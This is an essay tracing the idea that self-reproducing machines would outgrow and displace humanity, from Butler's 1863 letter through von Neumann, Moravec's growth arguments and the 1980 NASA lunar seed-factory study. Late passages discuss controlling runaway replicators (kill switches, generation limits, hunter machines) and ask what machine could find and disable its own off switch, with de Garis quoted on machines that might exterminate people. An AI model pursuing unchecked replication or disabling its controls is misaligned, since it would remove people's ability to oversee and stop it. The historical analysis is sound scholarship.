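# Robots as successors: the argument that machines would outnumber and outcompete humanity, from the 1970s to the 1990s

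## What the arguments claimed and where they came from

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, a few roboticists and futurists argued that machines would one day take humanity's place. Their argument required only human-level machines, meaning ones that can do any work a person can do, about as well. If such machines cost less to make and keep than people do, and could build more machines faster than people can raise children, employers would use machines instead of people, the machines would multiply, and people would become a small and shrinking part of the economy and of the population of thinking beings. Moravec (1976) wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that machines "only as clever as human beings" would still have enormous advantages in competition with them.

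Hans Moravec earned his doctorate at Stanford University in 1980 with a camera-equipped robot that took about five hours to cross a cluttered obstacle course, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography*. He then ran Carnegie Mellon's Mobile Robot Lab and set out his forecasts in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998). Hugo de Garis, the other main figure, headed the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. The Krasnow Institute, introducing him as a seminar speaker, said he was assembling tens of thousands of small evolved neural networks into an "artificial brain", which was first meant to control a life-sized robot kitten.

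### Succession and conquest

Machines could displace people through succession, in which they grow faster and earn more than people do, or through conquest, in which they take power by force or coercion.

In Moravec's early example of succession, robots can build orbiting power stations more cheaply than human crews, who need air, pressure and shelter, so builders use robots. Communities with more machines per person then expand faster than the rest, and people eventually become a negligible fraction of what lives in the solar system, even though nobody has attacked them. De Garis raised the possibility of conquest. Writing for *Times Higher Education* at the end of the 1990s, he expected the next century's politics to centre on whether to build "godlike brains that one day may decide to exterminate us".

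A forecast of conquest has to give reasons why machines would turn on people and why they would win. A forecast of succession needs neither, because machines that obeyed every law and contract could still crowd people out. It needs a difference in cost and growth between machines and people, and enough time for that difference to take effect. It also has to show why being outnumbered would harm people, who could in principle live well as a millionth part of a vast machine economy.

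### Growth rates

A population that grows at a steady percentage rate doubles over a fixed period, called its doubling time. If it starts at size N and doubles every T years, its size after t years is N × 2^(t/T).

An example with invented numbers shows why T matters so much. If machines begin at one millionth of the human population and double every two years, while the human population doubles every fifty, the ratio of machines to people grows by a factor of 2^(t/2 − t/50) over t years. Machines then equal people in number after about 42 years and outnumber them a million to one after another 42. The timing depends much more on the difference in growth rates than on the number of machines at the start. Starting with a thousand times as many machines would bring equality forward by only about 21 years, while a doubling time of four years instead of two, from the original starting number,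 would delay it to about 87 years.

The human population in this example keeps doubling every fifty years, and only its share of the total collapses. Neither population can keep growing this way, because exponential growth exhausts the resources it depends on. To show that machines would replace humans, the argument also needs an account of what happens at that limit, and this account came from ecology.

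### Two populations in one niche

Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized a rule from ecology as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche and the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the faster one eventually replaces the slower one completely. Hardin added that no two rates in the real world are ever exactly equal, so in practice one population always multiplies faster.

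His illustration is a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined balance reaches two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to his holdings. The confiscations don't change the ratio between the accounts, but the difference in interest rates keeps shifting it toward the second depositor, who eventually has all the money.

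Because the total is capped, the depositor whose money grows more slowly has a falling share that becomes a falling sum of dollars, and finally nothing. Without the cap, both depositors would grow richer forever, one a little faster than the other. The cap stands for the limited food and shelter that any real environment can supply. For machines and people, the equivalent limits would be on energy, land and raw materials.

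At Hardin's interest rates, the ratio between the accounts takes roughly 7,000 years to double. If the depositors start with equal balances, the slower-growing account takes the better part of 200,000 years to lose its last penny. That is quick on the geological timescale Hardin had in mind, but a forecast about the next century requires a much larger gap in growth rates than "the least bit faster". This is why so much of the later argument concerns how quickly a factory could copy itself.

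Laboratory evidence mostly supports the rule. The University of Michigan's *Competition and Resource Scarcity* describes bottle experiments with *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in which the same species eliminated its rival every time. The zoologist Thomas Park spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. Hardin reported that one species always died out, but not always the same one, even when Park held conditions as constant as he could. Evidence from outside the laboratory fits the rule less well. Many species of plankton drift in the same water, compete for the same few nutrients, and persist together.

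Hardin did not think the coexistence of two similar species could refute the principle. The ecologist assumes that they must differ in some way and looks for the difference. Hardin admitted that this looks circular, and defended it by comparing it to Newton's first law, which nobody can test in isolation either. Even if that defence is fair, the principle cannot show that machines will displace people, only that if the two coexist, some difference in how they live must explain it. Whether human-level machines and humans share a niche, or could settle into separate ones, remains a question of fact.

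### Selection among firms

People compete with machines, if at all, for wages, customers and the things money buys rather than for food, so the argument also needs a version of natural selection that works on businesses. Alchian (1950) had supplied one in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Economists usually assumed that firms try to maximise profit. Alchian pointed out that under uncertainty no firm can know which action will do that, but that for many purposes this makes no difference, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasons for their decisions.

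He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so all the traffic is soon on that road, though no traveller chose it wisely or changed course. If the petrol is moved to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, again without any driver changing his mind.

The same reasoning applies to succession if cheap machine labour takes the place of petrol. Companies could produce a world without human workers even if none of them wanted it. Some will automate because they have studied the costs, some because it is fashionable, and some by accident. If automation pays, those firms will survive, and an economist could predict this without knowing any manager's motives. Alchian was careful, however, about inferring from a firm's survival how good its methods were. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician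 Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. A firm's survival is therefore weak evidence that its methods were better.

The comparison with biology also leaves out politics, since people, unlike beetles, can pass laws to limit competition. Hardin observed that people who expect to lose an unrestricted competition commonly try to restrict it, with cartels, trade unions, minimum-wage laws and rules against monopoly, and he quoted the nineteenth-century philosopher F. A. Lange on the "struggle against the struggle for existence". Moravec offered a partial reply by applying selection to whole societies, arguing that a society that holds back is eventually overtaken by those that expand fastest. This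 seems the weakest of the borrowings. Alchian's reasoning works well where there are thousands of firms and failures are frequent, but countries are few, seldom fail, and can make treaties with one another.

### Butler's letter of 1863

The idea that machines might succeed humanity arose long before the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Cambridge graduate who ran a remote sheep station and had read *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in the colony.

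Butler began by arguing that machinery had advanced by "gigantic strides", from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants had barely changed. He treated this as evolution, with usefulness to people playing the role that natural selection plays for living things. He suggested that clocks might die out, as the great extinct reptiles had, and leave only watches. Engineers were daily giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. He therefore concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

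Butler expected machines to domesticate humans, as humans had domesticated the horse and the dog. Machines would probably treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and, above all, produce their young until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. Butler thought that development was remote, though he noticed that machines already helped to make machines and that people had every interest in encouraging this. Later in the letter, he abruptly called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He wrote that any objection that this was impossible would only prove that human servitude had already begun.

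It is hard to know how seriously to take Butler's argument, since commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it (Taylor and Dorin, *Babbage Meets Darwin*, 2020), and in 1865 he published a rival picture in which machines are extra limbs that extend the human body. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) came closer to the later economic argument. In it, the market drives the breeding of machines because people profit from each improvement, and machines reproduce collectively, much as a city does, without any one of them having to copy itself whole. In 1879 George Eliot added mass unemployment, which would begin with less skilled workers and eventually reach the most intellectual. Taylor and Dorin, in *The Next Evolution*, find some later writers who were more hopeful, including the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, and who saw mechanical successors as a way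 to extend humanity's reach beyond its own extinction. Moravec's talk of inheritance belongs to this more hopeful tradition.

In his letter, Butler argued that machines would win because they would become superior and people would come to depend on them. He gave no growth rates or prices. He also recognized a gap in his argument, since he did not know how a machine could have offspring.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

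The mathematician John von Neumann filled that gap, in principle, in a 1948 lecture published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from the puzzle that living things reproduce without becoming simpler, while machines seemingly could not. A machine that builds another seems to need both a complete description of the product and the equipment to carry it out, so the product should always be simpler than its maker. A machine that carried a full description of itself would also apparently have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

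Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. Into it he put a machine with three components. The constructor, A, reads a set of instructions and builds whatever they describe. The copier, B, duplicates any set of instructions without interpreting it, as one might duplicate a punched tape. The controller, C, runs the other two in order:

1. C has A build the machine that the instructions describe.
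2. C has B make a copy of the instructions.
3. C inserts the copy into the new machine and sets it loose.

When this machine is given instructions that describe A, B and C together, A builds a second A, B and C, and the copier gives the new machine its own copy of the instructions. The duplicate is complete and can repeat the process. This avoids the endless regress because the instructions describe only the three components and not themselves. The machine uses the instructions twice, following them to build the components and copying them for the duplicate.

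Von Neumann compared the instructions to genes and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. He saw that the instructions could describe a further machine, F, along with the original three components. The whole machine would then produce an F each time it reproduced. An accidental change in the F part of the instructions would pass to the offspring without stopping them from reproducing, so such machines could evolve. F may be the most important part of the scheme for the economics of succession, because it makes the machine a factory that produces both goods and more factories.

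Von Neumann's proof was about logic, and the reservoir makes the task much easier than the real one because it supplies finished parts. Taylor and Dorin point out in *From Idea to Reality* that the design also leaves out fuel, energy and repair. Von Neumann worked out only one version in detail before his death in 1957, a pattern on a grid in which the machine and its instructions filled about 200,000 squares. No computer ran even a simplified form of it until 1995. A physical machine would have to mine and refine its own ore, make its own components and power the whole process. A 1980 NASA study addressed this problem with a design for a factory on the Moon.

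## Moravec's first argument: cheaper machines that multiply faster, 1976 to 1988

Two years before the NASA study, while still a graduate student at Stanford, Moravec had explained why someone would want a factory that copies itself and what its growth would mean for people. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* is dated July 1976, but the version in circulation is a 1978 revision, so it doesn't show how much of the argument he had worked out by 1976. *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977) made the same argument in the same words, so it was complete by September 1977 at the latest. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) added a reason why no country could safely hold back.

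The argument changed little over the next ten years. According to Moravec's *Publications*, the magazine *Analog* printed the first essay in February 1979, and the second came out in an anthology in 1982. Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, repeated the 1978 forecast almost word for word but softened one passage. In 1978 he had criticized "a vociferous minority" for wanting the United States to halt technological development, and had compared the influence their ideals would eventually have to that of religious cults. The 1984 version called a halt "an occasionally fashionable idea" and dropped the comparison to cults. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* in October 1988, more than a decade after he first worked out the argument.

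### From lower costs to a vanishing share

Moravec's reasoning has six steps:

1. Human-level machines cost less to make and keep than people do, so the same resources support more of them.
2. Engineers can specialise a machine for its job, program it to work without tiring, and build it for places such as the deep sea and outer space, where keeping a person alive is very expensive.
3. Machines can also work as programmers and engineers, improving the design of machines, so each generation is cleverer and cheaper than the last.
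4. A community with more machines per person therefore expands faster than one with fewer.
5. The communities that can sustain the fastest expansion come to dominate.
6. In the long run, the ratio of people to machines approaches zero.

Moravec estimated in 1978 that matching one human brain would take about 10,000 of the fastest scientific computers and cost a hundred billion dollars, which he called "an offer easily refused". But the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s, and he expected that trend, together with special-purpose circuits, to bring the price of a human-level machine down to about a year's salary within twenty years.

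At that price, people would struggle to compete. A machine running day and night works 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40, so, leaving aside power and repairs, it would do an employee's yearly work in about twelve weeks. If the trend held for another five years, a new machine would cost about five weeks' pay.

In space, machines already had an advantage that didn't depend on very cheap computing. Moravec pointed out that Apollo had spent forty billion dollars putting people on the Moon, while Viking had landed machines on Mars for one billion. A Viking lander could do far less than an astronaut, but he argued that landers with human abilities, staying for years, would have taught us much more about Mars than Apollo taught us about the Moon.

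John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name and directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, doubted that fast hardware would produce human-level machines. McCarthy (1976) replied to Moravec's early paper on processing power in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, writing that current ideas might not be adequate even with a billion times the computing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers might reach human level if someone programmed them well enough. His objection challenges Moravec's date more than his argument. If human-level machines had to wait for new ideas, hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and the first such machines might cost much less than a worker from the start.

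Moravec considered self-improvement the most significant of the machines' advantages, and within a paragraph he moved from machines no cleverer than people to pocket calculators that out-think them. But machines that never got any cleverer would still come to outnumber people if they were cheap and factories built them fast enough, so the essay is not only a forecast about superior intelligence. Self-improvement speeds this up and makes it harder for people to keep any job for themselves.

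Moravec also wrote that people would lose out "regardless of how benevolent these machines are made". This is correct about numbers, because benevolent machines would outnumber people as quickly as callous ones that multiplied at the same rate. But in 1978 he called machines "our obedient and able slaves", and an obedient machine stops multiplying when its owner tells it to. If machines are obedient, people become a vanishing minority only if owners keep choosing to build more of them. The forecast then depends heavily on his reasons for thinking that nobody could choose otherwise.

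### An example with invented numbers

Moravec wrote that robot factories in the asteroids would multiply exponentially if they reproduced faster than they wore out, but these essays contain no growth rates.

Suppose that factories add 45 percent a year to the stock of machines, that 10 percent of machines wear out each year, and that the human population grows by 1 percent a year. The machines then grow by 35 percent a year. If b is the rate of building, w the rate of wearing out and h the rate of human population growth, and growth compounds continuously, then

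machines per person after t years = machines per person at the start × e^((b − w − h)t).

The table starts with a million people and a thousand machines. Here b − w − h is 0.34, so a thousandfold rise takes ln(1000) ÷ 0.34, or about 20 years.

| Year | People | Machines | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1 |
| 41 | 1.5 million | 1.5 billion | 1,000 |
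| 61 | 1.8 million | 1.8 trillion | 1 million |

(If growth compounds once a year instead, each thousandfold rise takes about 24 years.)

With these numbers, machines can outnumber people without anyone having to die or become poorer. By year 41, the human population has grown by half, and there are a thousand machines for each person.

The formula also shows that Moravec's condition is slightly too weak for his conclusion. For machines to multiply faster than people, factories must build them at a rate higher than the wear rate and the human population growth rate combined. The speed of growth depends heavily on durability. At a wear rate of 10 percent, a machine lasts ten years on average. If it lasted two and a half years, the wear rate would be 40 percent, and the first thousandfold rise would take about 173 years instead of 20. Moravec had good evidence that computers were getting cheaper,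 but none about how long a robot would last while mining an asteroid. NASA's engineers were the first to estimate figures for a whole factory.

### How much people would slow the machines down

Moravec argued that communities in space with fewer people would grow faster, because people need food, air and living room, and the resources used to supply them could have gone into more machines. He wrote that the human part of a mixed society there would "function more and more as a parasitic drag".

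A second invented example suggests that this burden would shrink as the number of machines per person rose. A community has ten machines per person, and its machines would increase by 35 percent a year if people consumed nothing. Supporting each person uses resources that could build half a machine each year, which lowers the growth rate by 5 percentage points, to 30 percent. With a thousand machines per person, the same support would lower it by only 0.05 points.

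If the human population grows by 1 percent a year and the resources needed to support each person stay the same, a community of people and machines ends up about 15 percent smaller than a rival that began with as many machines and no people. The percentage gap then stops growing. That handicap might matter in a war, but it would not make the community disappear.

The result is quite different if people's consumption rises along with output, as it usually has. If they always consume enough to take 5 percentage points off growth, the rival's lead increases without limit and reaches a thousandfold after about 138 years. The people in the slower community still get about 29 percent richer each year. Their community falls behind because they spend part of an enormous income on themselves instead of investing it.

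So people must keep taking a substantial share of output for "parasitic drag" to support the claim that the fastest growers dominate, and that share would make people rich. People might also slow machines down in other ways, for instance by insisting on approving decisions that machines could make in a fraction of a second. Such delays could well get worse as machines multiplied and improved, and Moravec's phrase describes them better than it describes taking a share of output.

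### Whether machines would crowd people out

Moravec knew that humans could become a smaller share of the population without declining in number. In 1978 he wrote that they "will not necessarily become fewer, but the machines will multiply faster". This growth would harm people only if they and the machines needed the same things and there was not enough for both. Moravec expressed this condition when he called intelligent machines "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche" and said that they threatened human existence for that reason. If he was right about the niche, people are in the position of the depositor whose money grows more slowly in Hardin's savings bank.

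Moravec's own evidence, though, mostly concerns places where people do not live. Machines have their greatest advantage on the sea floor, on other planets and in open space, and no human population depends on metal from the asteroids. Species that feed in different places can coexist. He expected the machines to "explode into the universe, leaving us behind in a figurative cloud of dust", which sounds more like abandoning people than depriving them of what they need to live.

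But separate territories might not stay separate for long. Suppose that the machines in the example weigh 100 kilograms each and that a thousand of them begin to multiply in the asteroid belt at 35 percent a year. They would outweigh the belt after about 108 years and the Earth 22 years later. Growth would have to slow well before then, so at these rates the abundant resources in space would postpone scarcity by only a century or so.

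Moravec expected machines to operate on Earth as well as in space. His 1978 essay forecast household robots and automated assembly lines, which would use land and energy from the start. Whether people lost access to that land and energy would depend on what they owned and earned, a question economists took up in the 1990s.

### Why Moravec thought nobody could hold back

If owners decide how many machines to build, they could decide to build fewer. Moravec himself asked whether every sane person would try to delay intelligent machines for as long as possible. He answered that societies compete for resources as organisms do, and that those which automate are wealthier, survive hard times better and expand faster in good times. If the United States alone stopped developing technology, he argued, it would soon succumb either to the Soviet Union's armies or to its trading partners' economic success.

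Losing to trading partners need not make a country poor. Moravec predicted that the ideals behind its decision would become unimportant on the world scale, and a country that cared more about its way of life than its influence could accept that, as some small religious communities do. The military danger is harder to accept, because an army can end the way of life itself. So although Moravec's machines never conquer anyone, his explanation of why people would build them depends partly on the fear of conquest by other people.

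A binding agreement would remove both dangers, as long as it held, because rivals would stop too. Moravec still rejected the idea, because he thought humanity would almost certainly become extinct if "by some evil and unlikely miracle" everyone gave up progress. Sooner or later there would be a deadly virus, an asteroid, an exploding Sun, an invasion from the stars or a black hole. A bigger and more capable culture can detect and survive more of these dangers. He added that bigger disasters are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

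The mathematics of this last claim is sound. A civilization that reduces its risk of extinction quickly enough has a chance of surviving forever. If the risk starts at 10 percent per century and halves every century, that chance is about 81 percent. If the risk stays at 10 percent, the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about half a percent, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

But the argument is aimed at people who want to give up all progress, and hardly anyone who worried about intelligent machines would need to go that far. A treaty could restrict human-level machines and still allow people to develop vaccines and look for asteroids. It could also limit the growth of the machines without banning them. In the worked example, limiting that growth to 1 percent a year would hold the ratio constant at whatever level the parties had agreed on.

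The timescales don't justify haste either. The Sun is not the kind of star that explodes, and asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strike perhaps once in a hundred million years. Waiting a century to build human-level machines safely would add almost nothing to that risk. A natural pandemic is a more pressing danger, but medicine would seem to help more against it than robots in the asteroid belt.

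It is also unclear who would survive. Moravec counted the machines' success as the survival of human culture, and expected them to keep a record of human minds and genes from which they could rebuild living people "if an appropriate circumstance ever arose". For someone who wants living people to survive, the choice is between a small risk of extinction over a very long time and a future that might contain people only as stored information.

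The serious difficulty for a treaty is cheating. A state that secretly let its machines multiply at 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, would have 33 times as many after ten years and over a thousand times as many after twenty. Inspectors would have to detect this within the first few doublings, while the other parties could still respond. That would probably be easier with large factories on Earth than with small ones on asteroids. Moravec didn't discuss inspection. He made a strong case against a country with dangerous rivals stopping alone, but he gave no good reason to think that a narrower agreement among those rivals would be fatal, or even impossible.

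### Keeping up by becoming a machine

In the earlier essay, Moravec offered individuals another option, "for the egomaniacs among us", meaning people who would rather not watch their creations overtake them. He thought people fall behind because biological evolution works through DNA, sex and death, while machines develop through culture and technology, which are vastly faster. To keep up, people would need to transfer themselves to the faster process.

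Moravec considered redesigning people genetically but dismissed it as building robots out of protein, a material that is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. By 1978 he had also considered putting human brains into manufactured bodies. He thought this would suit the body to its surroundings but leave the brain's intelligence as limited as before.

His solution was what people now call uploading. He described the operation in detail:

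1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons.
2. It writes a program that imitates the clump, and runs the program on a computer beside the patient.
3. It connects the program to the surrounding brain through tiny relays, and gives the patient a button that switches between the program and the original neurons.
4. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the neurons.
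5. It repeats this, clump by clump, until the computer is doing the work of the whole brain.
6. Finally it disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

Moravec made the procedure gradual to answer the worry that the patient has died and a copy has taken over. The patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought. Readers evidently still worried, and in 1984 Moravec added three gentler methods. A scanner could read the whole brain at once, a wearable computer could spend decades learning to imitate its owner, or a computer connected between the two halves of the brain could gradually take over as the brain aged. He answered the objection that a scan only makes a copy by saying that a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original. This is a claim about personal identity, which no experiment with a button could settle.

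If uploading a person's mind works, the upload can think a thousand times faster than the person did and make copies of itself. It costs the same as a machine and can multiply like one, so it escapes the disadvantage that Moravec described. But uploading doesn't help people who stay biological. They face one more fast-growing competitor, and each person who uploads slightly lowers the ratio of people to machines.

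Uploaded people would not be secure either. Moravec expected them to exchange memories and skills, because others would often have better ones and the incentive to adopt them would be overwhelming. In the long run, he wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences", and individuals would blur into larger communal minds, perhaps together with the minds of whales and elephants. He seems to have found this attractive. But on his account, someone who uploaded to keep competing as the same person could do so only for a while, because the pressure to replace whatever is less efficient would continue inside the machine and apply to memories and personalities.

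### Genetic takeover in *Mind Children*

*Mind Children* repeated the idea of uploading from Moravec's older essays, including the surgeon who performs it. It also kept the idea of machines as offspring. The first essay had called them "progeny of our minds", and Moravec now wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The book's main addition was a biological theory of what was happening, genetic takeover. Moravec had used the term a year earlier in the title of a paper for a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1987).

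The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, from whom Moravec took the term, had proposed that the first living things carried their heredity in clay crystals rather than in DNA. A growing crystal can copy the pattern of flaws in the layer below it, so a pattern that helped crystals grow and spread would become more common. In this hypothesis, which nobody has proven, some crystals spread more because they helped form organic molecules. Eventually some of these molecules could copy themselves, more accurately and flexibly than clay could, and organisms no longer needed the clay.

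Moravec thought that culture was replacing DNA, as DNA may once have replaced clay. Genes produced brains that could learn, and people built up a large body of knowledge outside their genes, in libraries and computers. This culture still depends on biological people to maintain it. Moravec predicted that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture will then no longer depend on people.

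The comparison helps explain why, in the earlier argument, evolution would not prevent a species from building its own replacement. On Cairns-Smith's account, the organic molecules spread at first because they were useful to the clay, and became rivals only later. Machines likewise spread because each one is useful to its buyers, and natural selection cannot act in advance against later rivalry.

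Genes still shape the brains that absorb culture, so if a culture left its members with fewer descendants, people inclined to resist it could become more common. But that would take many generations, and Moravec expected human-level machines within decades. More recently, Nautilus reported that Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, two researchers in Maine, believe culture has overtaken genetics as the leading force in human evolution. Their claim is about how people adapt, however, and a culture that changes faster than human genes may still depend on people to carry it.

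Genetic takeover also doesn't imply that the old carrier is destroyed. Clay is still plentiful on Earth but no longer has a part in heredity. By the same reasoning, DNA could lose its role in carrying culture forward while people went on living and having children. Moravec went further in his book than in his essays. In 1978 he thought humans would not necessarily become fewer, but in 1988 he expected humanity to be "swept away by the tide of cultural change". To reach that conclusion from the growth rates or the theory of takeover, he also has to assume that machines would use up what people need.

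Moravec used the word "progeny" to make the prospect acceptable. He had argued in 1978 that people die anyway and are immortal only through their children and their culture, so they should be glad to see that culture become as robust as possible. In *Mind Children* he complained that while genes usually survive in relatives, much of what a person has learned dies with them. If people's knowledge and thoughts are what matter most about them, then machines that carry these on are heirs in a fairly strong sense. But children usually inherit when their parents die, and these machines would arrive while people and their human children were still using the inheritance. Moravec's use of the word "usurped" suggests that he saw this difference.

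McCarthy read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for the publisher and recommended it. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986), he called the projections of computing power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", and wanted Moravec to be franker about the wishful thinking in his ideas for building extremely small computers. He listed nine faults, none of which concerned the argument that machines would displace people.

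Moravec presented the takeover as something people could influence. Elsewhere in the book he borrowed Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution as a blind watchmaker and wrote that people had acquired partial sight, could choose goals, and could guide the watchmaker's hand. He wanted them to guide it towards minds that see further than their own. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that competition leaves no society free to abstain. If people can steer evolution towards intelligent machines, they may also be able to control how fast the machines multiply, and he had given no reason why they could do only the first.

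## Self-reproducing factories and their growth rates, 1980 to 1986

Moravec's forecast depended on factories that could copy themselves, but he had no design for one and no estimate of how fast it would work. In the summer of 1980, a team of academics and NASA engineers spent nearly ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara, in California, trying to supply both. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes their plan to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Unlike von Neumann's imaginary machine, which floated among finished parts, the seed would have to start with raw material. It would mine lunar soil, use it to build more of the factory, and switch to making goods for people once it was big enough.

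### From lunar soil to a second factory

The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could expect to deliver that much, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Once unpacked, the seed would be a disc 120 metres across, with a computer at the centre and a roof of solar cells. It would work in five stages:

1. Paving robots focus sunlight on the ground with mirrors and melt the soil into basalt slabs, which form the factory floor.
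2. Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig soil from a circular pit around the factory and refill the pit with waste.
3. A chemical plant separates the minerals and extracts metals and other elements from them.
4. A fabrication plant casts parts from metal and basalt, trims them with lasers, and makes electronics.
5. Assembly robots put the parts together, and mobile robots install the new machines at the edge of the disc.

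In another version, each factory would build three separate copies of itself, then switch to making goods. Reproduction would end after three generations, with 40 factories in total.

### How fast the factory would grow

The team assumed that the seed could make its own weight in machinery in one working year. They estimated that this would take 63 to 146 tons of equipment, including 15 to 76 tons for the chemical plant. Since 100 tons lies inside that range, they considered the design feasible, "at least tentatively". On these figures, replication could take about 8 to 17 months of work, or longer if some process proved harder than they thought. Their schedule allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night.

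If every factory builds its own copy, the number of factories doubles each working year. The team also considered having all the factories work together on one copy at a time. Each copy then goes into service sooner and helps build the next, so the number of factories grows about 2.7-fold a year, doubling about every eight months of work.

| Working years | Calendar years | Tons a year, simple doubling | Tons a year, factories cooperating |
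|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

The last figure was close to the whole world's yearly industrial output at the time. With simple doubling, the factories would need about 52 calendar years to reach it instead of 36. (The team's formula for cooperating factories is slightly too generous. A factory that makes its own weight in a year cannot be producing more than about 810,000 tons a year after ten working years, even if every new machine starts work at once.)

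Neither kind of growth could last, because about three billion seeds would cover the Moon completely. Reaching that number would take 65 calendar years with simple doubling and 45 with cooperation. Growth might slow much earlier, since a factory surrounded by others has no room to expand. If only the factories at the edge can build, the total grows with the square of time rather than exponentially. The team thought the inner factories could prevent this slowdown by sending materials and parts outward. Machines spreading to other stars would face a similar limit, because a population whose frontier advances at a fixed speed can grow no faster than the cube of time.

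### Closure

A factory that can make only 95 percent of itself needs outside help to reproduce. The team called a factory's ability to supply its own needs "closure", and applied the term to matter, energy and information. A factory on the Moon that depended on operators on Earth, for example, would lack closure of information. A factory has full closure of parts if it can make every kind of part it contains, in sufficient numbers and fast enough.

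Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a factory could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. The rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts," would have to come from Earth. These were microchips, ball bearings, precision instruments and other things that weigh little but are hard to make.

The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain the elements in one kilogram of new factory. A factory using the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms, while one designed to use only 18 elements would need 45. In both cases, though, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 percent of what the factory needed. Most of the digging would be for the last few percent, and Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that it might be cheaper to ship those materials from Earth.

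This calculation shows that the Moon has the raw materials for a computer, but not that a small factory could make one from them. The design allowed only about three tons of equipment for making electronics. The most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips now weigh about 150 tons each, more than the whole seed factory.

The world's industries together already achieve closure, because they make all the machines they use. Freitas and Zachary admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. The question still matters for any forecast of succession, because a population of machines that depends on thousands of human suppliers cannot outgrow those suppliers.

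### How a few missing parts can slow the whole factory

Suppose a 100-ton factory can double every year and make 95 percent of its own weight, and rockets bring it 100 tons of the missing parts a year. With enough parts, it would grow to 105 million tons in 20 years. But the rockets would deliver only 2,000 tons in that time, enough for 40,000 tons of new factory. If the factory could make 99 percent of its own weight, the limit would rise to 200,000 tons, still less than a five-hundredth of the total from unrestricted doubling.

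Once a part is in short supply, the factory can grow no faster in the long run than the supply of that part. If the scarce parts are chips, and chip makers on Earth increase their output by 7 percent a year, the factory's doubling time becomes about ten years, however quickly its robots can dig and pave. Chips are so light that rockets might carry enough of them for a very large factory, but chip makers would still have to produce them. Engineers could escape this limit by using fewer chips in each ton of machinery, or by learning to make chips on the Moon.

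### What the NASA team expected for people

The team had little time to consider social consequences and called their discussion a blueprint for further study. Like Moravec, they saw a danger in such machines. They wrote that a compact machine that multiplied freely on Earth could compete with people for living space and energy, and might smother them in its waste. This was one reason to put the machines in space, where nobody lived yet. They expected ordinary automation to transform industry on Earth in any case, and thought the transition was "certain to be excruciatingly painful".

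The team also calculated how quickly an investor would recover the cost of a seed. If the seed can produce goods worth its own price each year, and it grows a thousandfold over 20 years before selling anything, it then repays its cost in two days at 10 percent inflation. This assumes that a thousandfold increase in supply leaves prices unchanged. The team warned that so many goods would lower prices and profits.

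Owners might try to keep control of the technology by selling "mule" factories, which could make goods but not copies of themselves. The team expected a black market in kits that would let these factories reproduce, and doubted that any government or company could stop the technology from spreading for long.

The team was more confident about controlling large factories. Engineers could program a factory to stop after a set number of generations, or cut its power by radio, since all its electricity would come through one central system. Machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons would be harder to stop once there were many of them. The team suggested building other machines to hunt them, but this would work only if the hunters destroyed machines faster than the population produced them, so people would have to act early.

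The team also asked what the simplest machine was that could find and disable its own off switch. They thought it would need to be able to form new concepts, inspect itself, write programs and alter its own structure, but they could not say whether those abilities would be enough.

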